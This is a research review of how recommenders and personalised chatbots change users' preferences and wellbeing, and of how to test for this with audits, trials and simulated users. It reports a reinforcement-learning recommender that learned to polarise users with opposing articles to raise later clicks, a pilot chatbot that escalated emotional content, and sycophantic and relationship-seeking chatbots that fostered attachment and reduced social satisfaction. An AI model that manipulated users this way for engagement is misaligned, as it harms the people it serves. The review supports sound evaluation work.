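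The recommender starts without the scoring rule. It earns a reward, such as advertising revenue, that depends on the item picked, and it must keep the person's choices varied overall. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average reward close to that of the best fixed way of choosing menus. Some menus bring high rewards only late, and only if the recommender commits to them early, before there is evidence that they will. Their algorithm instead approaches the average reward of the best mix of items that the person could be led to choose whatever their history. Its regret, the total shortfall from this easier target, grows roughly like *T*^(3/4) over *T* rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Most highly varied mixes come close to being achievable whatever the person's history, which gives a platform a selfish reason to keep people's viewing varied.

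This result requires every item to keep some minimum appeal, however long the person has ignored it. The recommender must also be able to use the person's choices after a nearly even mix of items to predict their choices after any other history. Someone deep in an obsession might violate both assumptions. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) studies people whose older choices affect them less over time, and requires only that an item's appeal change smoothly with history. If people also like things more as they become familiar, the recommender can do nearly as well as if it could choose almost any mix of items for them. The recommender's reward doesn't depend on whether that mix is good for the person.

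*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure, before a recommender is released, how it would change users' preferences. The method evaluates simulated users' choices against three sets of preferences: those they have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The last set stands in for how tastes would change naturally.

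| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Aims for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would originally have slightly disliked. Training on all three values largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' tastes, though less.

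A company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated how well the worst one performed. When they trained a long-term recommender against this model, the model estimated the recommender's total across the three values as 7.17, while the true total was 3.36.

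These results depend on how the researchers built the simulated users. Certain tastes made those users more predictable, which rewarded the recommender for shifting users towards those tastes. The method also assumes that the designer knows how users' preferences lead to their choices.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use "user tampering" to mean a recommender changing people's opinions to get more engagement later. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

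In their simulation, a recommender offered each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "moderate left" user, for instance, started with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, 25% for a centrist article and 10% for a right-wing article. The researchers assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own side. The recommender used Q-learning and trained on five types of user.

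The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the articles to find out a user's politics. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly gave centrists what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with types of user it had not encountered before.

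This strategy makes sense only on the assumption that opposing views polarise people. Some studies of social media support the assumption, but Kasirzadeh and Evans call their version greatly simplified. A simple rule earned a similar reward by recommending the first ten articles at random and then keeping to the source with the best results. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary, yet the learner settled on it each time the researchers retrained the system.

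A population average would reveal the change in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, where the long-term recommender drove a group of similar users to the same new tastes. It could miss the change in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where left-wing users moved left and right-wing users moved right. With equal numbers on each side, the average political position would hardly change.

### Audits with automated accounts

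Outside researchers can't usually inspect a platform's recommender, so they create automated accounts, give them interests and record what the platform shows them.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to clone TikTok accounts by recording the data one account sent while watching videos and replaying it from new accounts. The clones had the same viewing history as the original and received a similar share of videos on the test topic. The researchers could then make the clones behave differently and test how each kind of behaviour affected the feed.

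An account searched for one topic and watched 25 videos on it. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. When the topic was cooking, 44.5% of the feed was cooking videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The figures were 44.5% and 1.5% for sports betting, and 38% and 1.5% for fitness.

The researchers then tested ways to get rid of a topic. In a trial with cooking videos, clones that kept watching them got 30.5% cooking videos, clones that skipped them got 16%, and clones that marked them "Not Interested" got 4.75%. That button is hidden in a menu, so many users may not know about it.

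In the last stage, some accounts that had been skipping a topic started watching it again. In 11 of 15 runs, they soon got significantly more of it than matching accounts that kept skipping. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but any system that responds to viewing would show this difference. Testing whether the old interest made the feed return to the topic more easily would have required comparing these accounts with new ones that started watching it for the first time.

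How a feed responds to a user's interest also depends on the topic. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts for up to 15 days, about an hour a day. A language model decided which videos each account would watch, like and bookmark. In one part of the study, 32 accounts started with an interest in one of four disputed topics and also watched any cooking videos that appeared. The eight accounts interested in US politics got 5,117 videos about it in total. The totals for the other topics were 735 for the flat-earth theory, 126 for vaccines and six for climate change, as cooking gradually took over those feeds. An average over the four topics would not describe any of these groups well.

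Accounts that started with videos from one side of US politics mostly kept getting videos from that side, and the mix did not drift. Four accounts that watched both sides equally got mainly left-leaning videos, though Pecher and colleagues note that news events at the time may explain this.

These audits show how a feed responds to an interest, but not what the person would have watched otherwise. To address this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used the viewing histories of 125 real people in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed only YouTube's recommendations, with one choosing the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

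The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for those who watched the most far-right videos. When bots in another test switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

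This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations at the time led most people towards extremes. The study also looked closely at the far-right group, which made up only 1.12% of the viewing histories. A random sample of 125 histories would have included one or two from this group, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately chose 93.

But the real people may have found some of their videos through recommendations, and earlier recommendations may have shaped their tastes. The comparison therefore can't separate tastes they brought to YouTube from tastes they developed there. Bots also have no tastes to change, so they can show whether a feed drifts while its user stays the same, whereas the models of Carroll and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh and Evans are about users who change.

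### Random changes to real people's feeds

Experiments with real people can measure such changes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to spend seven weeks in 2023 with either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Some people therefore kept the type of feed they had been using, and others switched.

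Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on their opinions. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

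Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow are part of the explanation. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people began following those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was off. Another possible explanation is that the 24% of participants who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were the sort of people who are easier to influence.

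If an algorithm has already changed people, an experiment that switches it off can fail to detect that change. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a temporary change to the feed doesn't undo the algorithm's earlier influence on whom people follow. A chronological feed can also contain posts that friends found through their own algorithmic feeds and shared.

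Some effects may not appear in individuals' answers. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed consistently made online debate less segregated, but only an analysis of the whole network revealed this.

In the longest of these experiments, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) tried to improve people's feeds. They had 9,386 people install a browser extension that could rearrange their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months. The extension either used one of five methods, such as promoting posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value, or left the feeds alone. Together, the five methods reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards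 the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The effect could be larger if platforms made the change themselves, because the extension didn't work on phones and couldn't influence what other people posted. The small average could also result from larger changes in opposite directions for different people, and researchers would need many measurements of each person to find out.

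### Measuring one adolescent at a time

Research on adolescents has gone furthest in this direction, though it studies social media use in general rather than recommenders. Researchers disagree about whether social media is a main cause of young people's mental health problems or has a negligible effect. Average effects are often small. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian study of 1,195 adolescents, compared using social media for more than two hours a day with using it for less than one. The heavier use was associated with 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 people a year later.

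Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, asked 479 Dutch adolescents every evening for 100 days about their time on their favourite platforms and their happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends. The 44,211 diary entries were enough to estimate effects for each person separately. For 60%, more use was associated with lower scores on at least two of the three well-being measures and higher scores on none. For 13.6%, social media seemed to improve one measure, such as closeness to friends, and worsen another, such as self-esteem.

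An earlier study using the same approach, *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020), reached a very different result. It questioned adolescents six times a day for a week and found that after passive use, such as scrolling, 46% felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different kinds of use over different periods. But even in the earlier study, advice based on the most common result would have been wrong for the 10% who felt worse.

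Such percentages are less certain than they look. Van der Wal and colleagues had about 92 diary entries per person, and a simple correlation from that many entries has a margin of error of about ±0.2. Even if the true effect were weak and the same for everybody, some estimates would come out positive and others negative. Statistical models that combine information across people reduce this problem but can't remove it. The diaries also don't prove what caused what, since an unhappy day may lead to more scrolling.

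*Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) tested whether social media affects the same person in the same way over time. The researchers studied 297 adolescents for three weeks and again six months later, asking each for up to 126 reports per period. The correlation between the individual effects estimated in the two periods was only 0.05 to 0.25, depending on the outcome. Even at 0.25, the first estimates explain about 6% of the variance in the second. The first COVID-19 lockdown fell between the two periods and may have changed how social media affected people. Random error in the individual estimates would also lower the correlation.

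The person-by-person studies therefore suggest that a small average effect is a poor guide to how one adolescent is doing at a given time. But they give little evidence of a fixed group of vulnerable people whom a company could identify once and then protect. A trait more specific than "vulnerable" might predict harm better. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* found that depressive symptoms grew more in young adolescents whose mood reacted strongly to comparing themselves with people who seemed better off. The amount of social media they used didn't predict this growth.

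It is also unclear how much of any harm comes from recommendations. Van der Wal and colleagues found negative effects for TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and positive or no effects for Snapchat and WhatsApp. The first three rely heavily on recommended content, while people use WhatsApp mainly to talk to people they know. The difference could mean that recommenders do harm or, more simply, that talking to friends is better for people than watching strangers.

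### From ranked feeds to conversation

A recommender can only choose among things other people have made, whereas a chatbot writes new text for each person and so can fit its replies to that person much more closely. Its replies are also harder to audit. Kaplan and colleagues could count betting videos because TikTok shows the same videos to many people, and they could reproduce an account's history by replaying the videos it had watched. A chatbot's replies are private, and each one depends on what the user and the chatbot said before.

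Recommenders get far more feedback than chatbots do. Someone who scrolls through 200 short videos supplies 200 viewing times, and on TikTok this was enough to change the feed substantially. Chatbot users rarely rate replies, and Meta found that only about one reply in 1,000 got a heart. A chatbot would therefore adapt to each person much more slowly than a feed does, unless it learned from what people write as well as from their ratings.

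The lasting effect of X's algorithm depended partly on the accounts people followed, which have no direct equivalent in a chatbot. But stored memories could have a similar effect, as could habits or opinions a person has formed with the chatbot's help. An A/B test that switches personalisation off for long-standing users might then show no difference even though personalisation had affected them. Switching personalisation on for people who have never had it would be more informative.

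## Following real people over days and weeks

Four trials published since 2025 have followed people for five days to four weeks, starting from their first conversation with a chatbot. Two of them randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that remembered them or one that didn't.

### What repeated measurement adds

A longitudinal trial starts by measuring each person before the chatbot can affect them. In a trial run by MIT and OpenAI, each extra point of loneliness at the start was associated with 0.88 extra points at the end. Most of the difference between two people's final scores therefore comes from how lonely they were at the start, and without the baseline measurement, researchers could easily mistake that difference for an effect of the chatbot.

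Later measurements show each person's trajectory. Analysts usually describe it with a model like this one:

*Y*ᵢₜ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*P*ᵢ + *β*₂*t* + *β*₃(*P*ᵢ × *t*) + *u*₀ᵢ + *u*₁ᵢ*t* + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *Y*ᵢₜ is person *i*'s score at session *t*, and *P*ᵢ is 1 if that person's chatbot is personalised and 0 otherwise. The average score changes by *β*₂ per session without personalisation and by *β*₂ + *β*₃ with it. The person's starting level differs from the average by *u*₀ᵢ, their rate of change differs from the average rate by *u*₁ᵢ, and *ε*ᵢₜ is day-to-day scatter.

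This separates personalisation from exposure. People get used to a chatbot whether or not it remembers them, so comparing the same users before and after they get a memory feature would mix the two effects. In a randomised trial, both groups have the same number of conversations, and *β*₃ measures what personalisation adds. But *β*₂ also includes anything else that changes over the same days, such as the season or practice with the questionnaire. Ruling those out requires a group that uses no chatbot.

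### Five days with a memory, a profile or neither

For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- In the control group, the chatbot started afresh every day.
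- In the memory group, it received a summary of the person's earlier sessions.
- In the survey group, it received a profile that another model had written from a long questionnaire about the person's values, life events and habits.

The researchers preregistered their main analyses, publishing the plan before they collected the data, and corrected these results for the number of tests. All other results are exploratory and uncorrected.

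Participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot, a preregistered outcome, by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles, from separate to almost fully overlapping. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session in the control group, and neither kind of personalisation significantly changed that rate. Average closeness over the five days was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile.

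Another preregistered outcome was over-reliance. After the last session, participants listed uses for a paperclip and believed that each valid use would earn them ten cents. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions, ten of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. People in the personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. Personalisation also did not significantly affect how deep people found their conversations or whether they regretted sharing information.

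Participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking different advisers about personal issues. Over the five days, comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups, while comfort with friends and experts held steady in the survey group. In the preregistered comparison, the gap between comfort with the chatbot and comfort with experts was 0.30 points smaller in the survey group than in the control group, on a seven-point scale. The result for friends was not statistically significant. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show that talking to one caused the fall.

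The exploratory results suggest some effects of personalisation. The researchers used a language model to count the opinions, feelings, experiences and facts that people disclosed about themselves. This count rose by 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group (*p* = 0.011 for the difference). People in the memory group didn't report deeper conversations, so they may have shared more without noticing. They also accepted about half a suggestion more than the control group, out of a possible ten, for ways to use a paperclip (*p* = 0.027). The paper's models contain 71 terms across 16 outcomes, so three or four would be expected to fall below *p* = 0.05 even if none reflected a real effect.

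A stronger exploratory result showed the opposite effect. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile. The memory chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on, but it was already instructed to personalise its replies. Those instructions probably reduced people's willingness to act on its advice, regardless of what the chatbot knew about them.

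The null result for closeness is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate average effect over five days, though it does rule out a large one. The 95% interval for the extra rise in closeness with memory runs from about −0.03 to 0.09 points per session. At the upper end, memory would have added over a third of a point by the fifth session, compared with a rise of 0.6 points in the control group.

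### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity, to vary how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model might, for example, express emotions or claim to have had personal experiences. The researchers set the dose by multiplying the vector by a value *λ* between −1 and 1, with negative values making the model colder and more formal. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model received summaries of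 earlier conversations.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (those with positive *λ*) 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a 100-point scale, but the gap fell to four points by the twentieth session. Attachment grew over the same month. People who had the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when each week's conversations ended, by an average of six points, and this difference increased over time. They also became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, by about six points. In a separate trial in which 1,506 people had just one session, a relationship-seeking model had no significant effect on such intentions a month later. A one-session test would therefore have overstated how much people like this behaviour and missed some of its effects on them.

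Over the month, there was no detectable benefit or harm to well-being. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between users of the relationship-seeking and colder versions, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

Memory had little effect on most outcomes. It didn't change how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the model, or their emotional or social health. It did make people see the model as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool (three points out of 100) and as more conscious (4.5 points). The null results are more informative because people noticed the memory, rating how well the model seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without.

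### Heavy use and sycophantic advice

The other two trials didn't randomise personalisation, but they measured harms that a personalised chatbot might cause. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

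People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, after allowing for where they had started. But the researchers didn't randomise how much people used it, so growing loneliness could have led to more use as easily as the reverse. Voice users were slightly less lonely and dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time on it. That comparison is hard to interpret because the voices led people to use ChatGPT for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text), so voice and text users with equal times may not have been alike to begin with.

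Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, partly because the researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row. If people who disliked the chatbot or felt worse dropped out, the results would miss them. Heavy users were also rare. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the maximum was 28. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed over three million real conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. A trial that recruits from the general public and asks for five minutes a day will include few such users.

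Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal decisions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or used no study chatbot. The decisions were questionable, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. None of the versions remembered earlier conversations.

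People who used the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with others. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The researchers had preregistered advice-seeking as a main outcome and social satisfaction as an exploratory one. Three other main outcomes, including how well people felt understood by other humans, showed no significant effect.

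This trial shows that three weeks of a chatbot's bad behaviour can shift an average if the behaviour affects everyone. It also bears indirectly on personalisation, because Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made several models much more sycophantic. If memory has that effect in daily use, it could reduce social satisfaction, even though it did little on its own in the other two trials.

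### None of these chatbots learned from a reward

| Trial | Length | What the researchers randomised | Adaptation to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tailored to you* | 5 days | Memory, survey profile or neither | Text added to the prompt |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking, topic, memory | Text added to the prompt in half the groups |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text or voice, topic | Not varied |
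| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Sycophancy, or no chatbot | None |

In the two trials that varied personalisation and in the eight-week persuasion experiment, the chatbot accumulated information about each person but was not rewarded for using it to get a better reaction. The null results are therefore good evidence about the effect of adding facts to a prompt, but weak evidence about the effect of optimising for each user.

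In a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the DeepMind researchers changed its instructions to prevent this. That was the right decision for the participants, but it removed a behaviour that a reward might have encouraged. If emotional escalation kept some people talking, a chatbot rewarded for conversation time would have learned to do it more with those people.

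Other results suggest what might happen if a chatbot were rewarded for engagement or for being the one users choose. Kirk and colleagues found that engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking, around *λ* = 0.5, so a chatbot tuned for engagement would probably end up near the dose that creates the most attachment. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A chatbot that learned from each person's choice would become sycophantic with just over half of these people and not with the rest.

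### Averages over people who change in different ways

A trial that measures the same people for weeks but reports only the mean of each group can miss the same harms as an A/B test.

*Tailored to you* reports in an appendix that closeness rose by an average of 0.15 points per session, but the estimated variance of this slope between people was 0.12 (a standard deviation of 0.35). If the slopes are normally distributed, the average hides a fall in closeness over the five days for about a third of people and a rise of at least half a point per session for about one in six. Closeness isn't a harm in itself, but slopes for loneliness or dependence could vary just as much.

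The paper gives one variance for all three groups together. If memory affected people in opposite ways, the slopes would usually be more spread out in the memory group. Reporting the variance for each group would be an easy way to look for this.

Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking for the model and sadness at the end of each week's conversations were rising or falling. In 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, a pattern the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. The percentage means little by itself, because a quarter of people would show this pattern if both measures drifted up or down at random. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one, and for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking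 model instead of policy with a colder one.

One in 23 is about 4%. This is a net figure, so the share of people pushed into the pattern could be higher. The classification also counts tiny and large changes the same, so it doesn't show how badly the worst-affected people did. The paper doesn't report the same comparison for memory.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for vulnerable groups in their three-week trial and found that the effects on the main outcomes were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This is some evidence that the harm was widespread, but it covers only the traits the researchers measured. They had planned to let the rate of change differ between people in their weekly models, but the models they report let only the starting level differ.

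Estimating one person's slope takes many measurements. In the DeepMind trial, closeness ratings scattered by about 0.8 points around each person's trend. With five daily ratings, the margin of error for one person's slope is about ±0.5 points per session, which is larger than most of the slopes. With 20 ratings and a steady trend, the margin falls to about ±0.06. Four weeks of daily ratings would be much better than five days for finding the people who change most.

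### Switching conditions within one person

Even a precise slope doesn't show what personalisation did to someone, because they might have changed the same way without it. Evaluators can estimate the effect on one person by switching personalisation on and off in random order, perhaps day by day, and comparing the days with it to the days without it. Medical researchers call this an N-of-1 trial.

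If a person's ratings vary by 0.8 points from day to day, comparing 30 days with memory to 30 days without would estimate memory's effect on that person to within about 0.4 points. Narrowing this to 0.2 points, roughly the average difference in social satisfaction between the sycophantic and neutral groups, would take eight months.

The design also works only for effects that end when the condition ends, such as someone's mood after a conversation. Dependence or a changed opinion would carry over into the days without memory, and longer gaps between conditions help only if the effect fades.

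A micro-randomised trial makes the same kind of comparison much more often. The design comes from mobile health, where an app may have several chances a day to help someone. In HeartSteps, a trial for people with mild high blood pressure, the app randomly either sent or didn't send a suggestion to be active five times a day, then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. Over 90 days, this produces up to 450 small experiments per person. Researchers can use them to estimate, for example, whether suggestions work better at home or at work, or whether they stop working when people get too many.

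A chatbot company could do something similar by randomly deciding, at the start of each conversation, whether the chatbot may use its memories. This would show memory's short-term effects, such as whether the person follows the advice or stays up late talking. It would be much less useful for slow harms such as dependence, which develops over many conversations.

### Checking whether an algorithm really learned about a person

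HeartSteps is also a real example of per-user optimisation, although with a benign reward. After the first week of suggestions, a separate bandit algorithm for each person chose when to send them, learning when they led to more steps. It used a form of Thompson sampling and kept the chance of sending a suggestion between 20% and 80%, so every decision was partly random.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, asked whether these bandits had learned anything about their users. A bandit makes random choices and learns from noisy results, so it can settle on a firm prediction by luck. Luck, rather than successful learning, could therefore explain why one person's bandit predicted week after week that suggestions would help.

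Their check has three steps:

1. Score each person by how often the bandit predicted that a suggestion would help. A score of at least 90% or at most 10% counts as apparent personalisation.
2. Build a model of each person's steps from the data, set the effect of suggestions to zero, and run the bandit on this model 500 times.
3. Compare the real scores with the scores from these runs, in which there was nothing to learn.

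Of the 63 people with enough usable data, 18 showed apparent personalisation. That total could easily be due to chance, because about 20% of the 500 no-effect runs produced at least as many. But for 17 of the 18 people, the bandit had learned that suggestions nearly always helped, and none of the no-effect runs produced that many cases in this direction. When the researchers checked the 18 people individually, 13 had scores that luck alone would rarely produce.

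The check can also show which information about a person mattered. The HeartSteps team had expected engagement with the app to help predict when suggestions would work, but the apparent differences by engagement were no greater than chance would produce. Differences by how much a person's activity had recently varied were unlikely to be due to chance.

These results support the view that the bandits really learned, but most of them learned to send the suggestion, which a single shared policy might have learned too. The check also depends on a good model of how each person behaves, and it can't show whether what the bandit learned was good for the person. To run it on a chatbot, researchers would need the learning algorithm and its full record of choices and rewards, which usually only the company has. They could then find out whether a chatbot that flatters one user and challenges another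 is responding to a real difference between them or just to chance early results.

### Costs and ethical limits

The DeepMind trial paid participants $20 an hour, roughly $60,000 in total. Fang and colleagues paid $100 to each person who finished, about $98,000 in total. At the DeepMind rate, following 1,000 people every day for a year would cost about $3 million in payments alone.

These trials are large for psychology but small for finding a rare harm. If 2% of people are vulnerable, as in one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, each group in the DeepMind trial would include six or seven vulnerable people, and each of the nine groups in the MIT and OpenAI trial would include about two. Recruiting more people from a known risk group would help, but it would also put at risk the people most likely to be harmed.

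Researchers also have to protect participants, which changes what they can observe. Kirk and colleagues debriefed participants every week and gave them a button to end any conversation and report harm, which participants used only for technical problems. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use and gave people information about mental health support. In a responsible trial, researchers would stop or change a chatbot that was clearly hurting someone, so they would see only the early stages of a serious harm.

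No ethics board should allow researchers to let a chatbot learn from a problem gambler's ratings to see whether it starts encouraging bets. Researchers could study per-user optimisation with a harmless reward, as HeartSteps did, while watching for side effects. They could also test a protective change by giving a randomly chosen half of a product's existing users a version that doesn't learn from their ratings. For the dangerous cases, they have to rely on simulated people or on records of what has already happened to real people.

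## Testing with simulated users

A simulated user is a program, usually a language model with a written persona, that plays a person in a test. Testers can give it a gambling problem without anyone losing money, and can run months of conversations with it in about a day. AI laboratories already use simulated users to test single long conversations. To test a system that adapts to each person, they also have to let the system learn from each simulated user.

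### Running the learning process

A test has five steps:

1. Write a persona. It has visible traits, such as age, job and writing style, and a hidden state that the system can't read, such as loneliness on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has rules for how the person rates replies.
2. Start a new copy of the system for that persona, with memory and learning switched on.
3. Run a session, in which the simulated user writes messages and rates some of the replies.
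4. Update both sides. The system saves memories and adjusts its settings, and the simulation changes the hidden state in response to what the system said.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for dozens of sessions. Then score each reply, and also the whole trajectory: whether harmful replies became more common, when they began and where the hidden state ended up.

A benchmark measures *f*(*q*, *h*), the probability of a harmful reply to prompt *q*, for one fixed user history *h*. Here the history changes after every session:

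*h*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ, *r*ₜ),

where *c*ₜ is the conversation in session *t*, *r*ₜ is the user's ratings and *U* is the system's rule for updating itself. The test evaluates *U*, the process that produces every user's version of the system, instead of one frozen version. If that process involves chance, the tester should run each persona several times.

Users also adapt to AI systems. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), which models this mathematically, notes that users reword their prompts to get better answers and use a model less after seeing it make mistakes. A fixed script of user messages would leave out these changes in behavior.

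*COPE* (2026) tests a system with learning switched on. The system uses occasional feedback to update a learned representation of each simulated user over 51 interactions. But the test measures how well the system learns to satisfy these users, whose preferences are fixed. A safety test would also need to give each user a hidden state that the system could make worse.

### How many matched pairs a test needs

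A tester can check whether a trait changes how the system treats someone by creating two simulated people who differ only in that trait. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) uses a similar comparison for travel planning, giving the same tasks to a neutral traveller and to travellers with different personalities. The personalities lowered the assistants' scores by 13.1 points on average. Almost all of the loss came from choices that were not recorded, while the recorded choices were about as good as those for the neutral traveller.

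Suppose 2% of users would reward encouragement to gamble, and a system learns to encourage half of them. The tester creates pairs of simulated users with the same age, job and opening messages. In each pair, one user gives high ratings to encouragement and the other to honest advice. Each user has 30 sessions, and the tester counts the harmful ones among the last ten. A pair counts as different if one user has at least five more harmful sessions than the other. If both users had a 5% rate of harmful sessions, independent across sessions, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one pair in 10,000.

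If outcomes differ in six pairs and the vulnerable twin does worse in all six, the probability of a result this one-sided by luck is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The tester therefore needs enough pairs to have a good chance of finding six that differ.

| How the tester chooses pairs | Pairs that show the behaviour | Pairs needed for an 80% chance of finding six | Total sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, so 2% have the relevant trait | 1% | about 790 | 47,400 |
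| Deliberately, so all have the relevant trait | 50% | 15 | 900 |

In the random version, each person drawn from a realistic population is paired with a twin who lacks that person's main vulnerability, whatever it is. Oversampling needs about a fiftieth as many pairs, but the tester has to know which trait to include. With as many pairs as the random version uses, the tester could try 52 traits with 15 pairs each. Oversampling alone also can't show how common the harm is. To conclude that it affects 1% of users, the tester needs data from real people showing that 2% have the trait.

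Oversampling vulnerable users causes another problem if all users' ratings train one shared model, as the simulated ratings did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Ratings from a mostly vulnerable group would produce a different model than ratings from the real population. In that case, the tester should keep vulnerable users at 2% during training and oversample them only when testing the trained model.

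### Sixty sessions with a crisis halfway through

The most detailed multi-session test so far is about mental health. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, built personas from the chatbot histories of 22 people, who had donated a median of 364 sessions each. A language model condensed each history into facts about the person's life. The researchers then paired each history with every combination of six general tones, such as upset or reserved, six tones for health topics and two levels of health knowledge, producing 1,584 personas.

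Each persona had 60 sessions with an assistant that saved facts and summaries between sessions. Except in control runs, the simulated user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. In some runs the user never mentioned the crisis again, and in others the user brought it up one to three more times, following a script in which they were recovering, were stuck, had mixed feelings or claimed to be fine while still distressed. There were 14,256 simulations in total.

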